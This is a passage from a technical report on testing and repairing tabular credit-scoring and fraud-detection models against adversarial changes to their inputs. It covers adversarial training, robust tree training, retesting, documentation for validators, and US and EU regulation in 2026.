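The developer should correct the constraints at the same time. A constraint on the ratio can prevent the score from rising when a customer pays a larger share of the debt, but it can't guarantee that the score falls. In Hall's model, the developer should also drop the constraints on bills if they fail the retraining check described earlier.

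When a field the lender always records, such as repayment status, is blank, the safest response is to refuse to score the row. Hall suggests blanking values during training, but this is a weaker fix because the blanked rows would come from ordinary customers, 22.1% of whom defaulted in the card data. If the model learned to score a blank at about that rate, customer 18421 could still cut her score from 0.595 to about 0.22 by leaving the field empty.

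Reweighting is an option when the data contain a few relevant customers. Suppose five of the 20 late customers who paid 5,000 or more defaulted. The two-tree model gives each of the 20 a default probability of 0.71, so a new leaf for this group has G = 20 × 0.71 − 5 = 9.2 and H = 20 × 0.71 × 0.29 = 4.1. With λ = 1, the leaf's value is −1.8, which lowers their probability to 0.29.

Counting each of the 20 customers ten times changes that value only to −2.2, but it raises the leaf's term in XGBoost's formula for comparing splits, G² / (H + λ), from about 17 to about 200. Reweighting therefore mainly makes a split that separates these customers more likely, and it adds no information about them. With five defaults among 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. If none of the 20 cleared their debt, only new data can show the risk for customers who do.

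### Training against the worst allowed change

Adversarial training builds the search into the training itself. It chooses the model settings θ that give

min over θ of the average over training rows of [ max over x̃ in Δ(x) of J(θ, x̃, y) ],

where J is the loss, y is the recorded outcome of row x, and Δ(x) is the set of altered rows the search may reach from x. For a neural network, training alternates between the two parts. PGD looks for the altered rows with the highest loss, and then a gradient step adjusts the network's weights to lower that loss.

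The logistic regression used earlier to illustrate gradients has log-odds of 4a − 2b − 1, where a is lateness and b is payment. If each feature may move by 0.05, the worst change shifts the log-odds by 0.05 × (4 + 2) = 0.3. For the customer who defaulted, this raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.74. Training can reduce that shift by shrinking the two weights, which makes the score less sensitive to both lateness and payment.

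That helps when small changes move the score too much, but the over-limit fault is the opposite problem. The formula keeps the outcome y fixed however the row changes, so if the allowed changes include paying off the debt, the model learns to ignore repayment. The tester should leave such changes out of Δ(x) or give the changed rows new outcomes.

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* applied adversarial training to a small network. Its results cover only one unnamed credit dataset, although its abstract also mentions fraud data. A ten-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.05 cut the AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack to 0.666, recovering only about a tenth of the loss. The AUC on unaltered rows rose slightly, to 0.743.

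Calibration improved much more, with the average gap between predicted and observed rates under attack falling from 0.081 to about 0.03. The paper also reports that the attack on the original network raised expected portfolio losses by 5%. This figure appears to use the network's own probabilities, which the attack alters, so it doesn't show that more customers would default. One network on one unnamed dataset is weak evidence about credit models in general.

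### Adding found rows to a tree ensemble's training data

Tree ensembles need other methods, because PGD can't search them and training can't adjust a finished split in small steps, as it does a network's weights. Developers can add altered rows to the training data or change how the trees choose their splits.

Rows added to the training data need sensible outcome labels. Training on Hall's 10,000 altered rows, all labelled as defaults, would train the model to predict that people who pay huge sums on time usually default. If experts estimate that a row found by the search has a 25% risk of default, the developer can add it twice, as a default with a weight of 0.25 and as a repayment with a weight of 0.75.

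Melo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested this approach on about 34 million online card transactions, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. They used ten weeks of data for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing. Their loop, which starts from an ordinary boosted-tree model, works as follows:

1. Search for the best attack on a sample of the frauds in the training data, carrying each change through to the computed features.
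2. Replace those frauds with their altered versions and continue boosting.
3. Attack every fraud in the validation data afresh, and repeat until performance stabilises.

The researchers tried different sample sizes and settled on attacking 5% of the frauds. They measured performance by the area under the curve of frauds caught against false alarms, up to a false alarm rate of 1%. The ordinary model scored 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moderately strong attacks cut its performance by about 30%, and the strongest left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage.

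The repair lowered performance on unaltered test data by 4% to 7%, with the largest drops in the models trained against the strongest attacks. The best setting had lowered performance by only about 1% on the validation data, so a lender should measure the drop on data from a later period that was not used for tuning. Whether the repair is worthwhile also depends on how common attacks are. If it lowers performance by 5% on ordinary frauds and raises it by 25% on altered ones, it helps overall only when more than one fraud in six is altered.

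Models trained against cheap attacks, which excluded changing cards, resisted small attacks better than models trained against every kind of change. All the attacks were simulated. Melo and colleagues did not test on data from before and after a real change in fraudsters' behaviour, and leave this to future work.

Rajhans and Khawarey tried a simpler version in July 2026. They used Square Attack to alter training rows, with a limit of 0.3 standard deviations, then added enough altered rows to enlarge the training set by 25% and retrained once. The figures below are again averages over limits up to 0.3.

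On the phishing data, retraining raised XGBoost's average under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755 and lowered its accuracy on unaltered rows by only 0.001. But its average under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so the model became slightly weaker against that search. On the UNSW-NB15 network data, XGBoost gained 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump. These gains are smaller but more convincing, because the model also improved against searches that weren't used in the retraining.

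The random forest on the network data improved from 0.184 to 0.340 under Square Attack, but got only 7% of rows right at the widest limit. On the phishing data, the forest got worse, from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarey think the limit was too wide for a model that was already fairly robust, and suggest tuning the limit. Chance may also have contributed, since their two published figures for this forest before the repair, 0.793 and 0.769, differ by 0.024.

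Since the added rows ignored feasibility, some of the gains may come from teaching the trees to handle rows that could never occur.

### Choosing splits by their worst case

Robust tree training chooses splits on the assumption that an attacker can move rows across them. Suppose a split at a payment of 5,000 classifies 16 of 20 customers correctly, but six of those 16 paid within 500 of 5,000. A split at 9,000 classifies 15 correctly, and only one of those 15 paid within 500 of 9,000. If customers can shift their payments by 500, the first split gets only 10 right in the worst case and the second gets 14. Robust training therefore chooses the split at 9,000, while ordinary training would choose the one at 5,000.

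Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight training methods on six datasets, repeating each experiment seven times. Groot, Treant and "robust forests" choose splits by how they perform in the worst case. Robust Boost and Robust Trees adapt the same idea to boosting. Another method only adds random noise to the data. The study measured robust accuracy with a solver and the 2016 encoding, so the result didn't depend on how well an attack worked.

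The table shows median results for the two datasets closest to lending. Treant and the noise method are missing because they didn't produce results for the fraud data.

| Method | German credit, accuracy | German credit, robust accuracy | Fraud, accuracy | Fraud, robust accuracy | Fraud, training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 |
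| Groot forest | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Robust forest | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| Robust Boost | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 |
| Robust Trees | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 |

On the fraud data, Groot and the robust forest became much more robust with almost no loss of accuracy and little extra time. On German credit, robust training hardly helped. In that dataset, 70% of customers are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would score 0.70 in both columns. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can gain robustness just by predicting the larger class more often, so a lender should also check how many defaults or frauds the new model catches.

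The large effect on the fraud data should be treated with some caution. Gerlach and colleagues chose each dataset's distance limit so that an ordinary forest would lose about a tenth of its accuracy, but on the fraud data the ordinary forest in the table lost nearly nine tenths. The forests in the two stages had different settings, which may explain part of the gap. The gap suggests that the result depends heavily on how the developer tunes the trees.

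### Searching the repaired model afresh

A repaired model that scores the old rows correctly may have learned only those rows. Melo and colleagues point out that an adversarial example depends on the model's settings, so a search after training will probably find different ones.

Suppose the search on the two-tree model always raised the payment to 40,000, and the other late customers in the training data paid at most 20,000. If the developer adds the rows from the search to the training data, labeled as repaid, training might add a split at 30,000, halfway between the two amounts, and subtract 1.5 from the log-odds for payments above that. The table compares this narrow patch with the tree that tests whether the payment covers the bill. All four customers in the table are two months late.

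| Previous bill and payment | Original model | Narrow patch | Bill test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owed 40,000, paid 40,000 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Owed 25,000, paid 25,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Owed 200,000, paid 40,000 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Owed 2,000, paid 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The narrow patch corrects every old row, but the fault remains in the next cell, where customers clear debts between 5,000 and 30,000. The patch also halves the estimated risk of someone who still owes 160,000.

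The bill test is better, but a new search would still find the last customer in the table. Tree B adds 0.3 for a payment under 5,000, so that customer's log-odds are 1.5 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.3, and the model still predicts default. Changing the new leaf from −1.5 to −2.0 lowers the highest possible log-odds for a late customer who clears the bill to −0.2. A solver can then prove that the model never breaks the rule at a threshold of 0.5. The model would still score a customer who paid 39,900 of a 40,000 bill at 0.71 and one who paid all 40,000 at 0.25, so the developer may want to add splits at smaller shares of the bill.

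The rows from the original search provide a quick check that later versions don't bring the fault back. The main retest should use new starting rows, the same rules and at least as much computing time as the original search. It should also use more than one search method, because a repair can stop one method from finding adversarial examples that another can still find. For example, an altered context protected TabPFNv2 against CAPGD but not CAA. The tester then reruns the checks for scores that move in the wrong direction, glitches and features that should not matter, since a new split can make the model fail any of them.

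Retesting a model may take longer than repairing it. Gerlach and colleagues found that Groot and robust forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Robust Boost took about a tenth as long to verify as to train, but its training was so slow that the quick verification rarely made up for it.

Finally, the tester sends rows through the whole production system with the assertions off, to check whether the model itself has improved, and again with them on, to see which decisions customers will get.

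### What a validator should find on record

A validator, who checks the model independently of its developers, should be able to repeat the search and get the same scores. The record should contain:

- the definition of a wrong score, the feasibility rules, and the name of whoever approved them
- the exact model, data, software versions, random seeds, limits and running times, including searches that failed or timed out
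- the simplest row for each fault, its cause, and the number of real customers affected
- the chosen repair, the reasons for rejecting others, and performance on ordinary data before and after
- the fresh search against the repaired model, and any faults the lender decided to accept
- every active assertion, its owner, how often it fires, and when the lender will review it

### US guidance and the EU AI Act in December 2026

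The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. It applies to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it covers tree-based credit models. It describes sound practice for testing, validation, monitoring and documentation, including critical review by independent experts. It extends these principles to models bought from vendors, but it doesn't prescribe an adversarial search.

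The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple fixed rules, so a scoring-time assertion probably doesn't count as a model by itself. The bank should still document the assertion as part of the system.

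The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced an upcoming request for information on banks' use of AI. In November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), that framework focuses more on generative and agentic systems and creates no new expectations. Lenders can still expect questions, since CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners had begun asking banks how they use AI in lending.

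Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, but the Act exempts those that detect financial fraud from that category.

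These duties don't yet apply to credit models. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.
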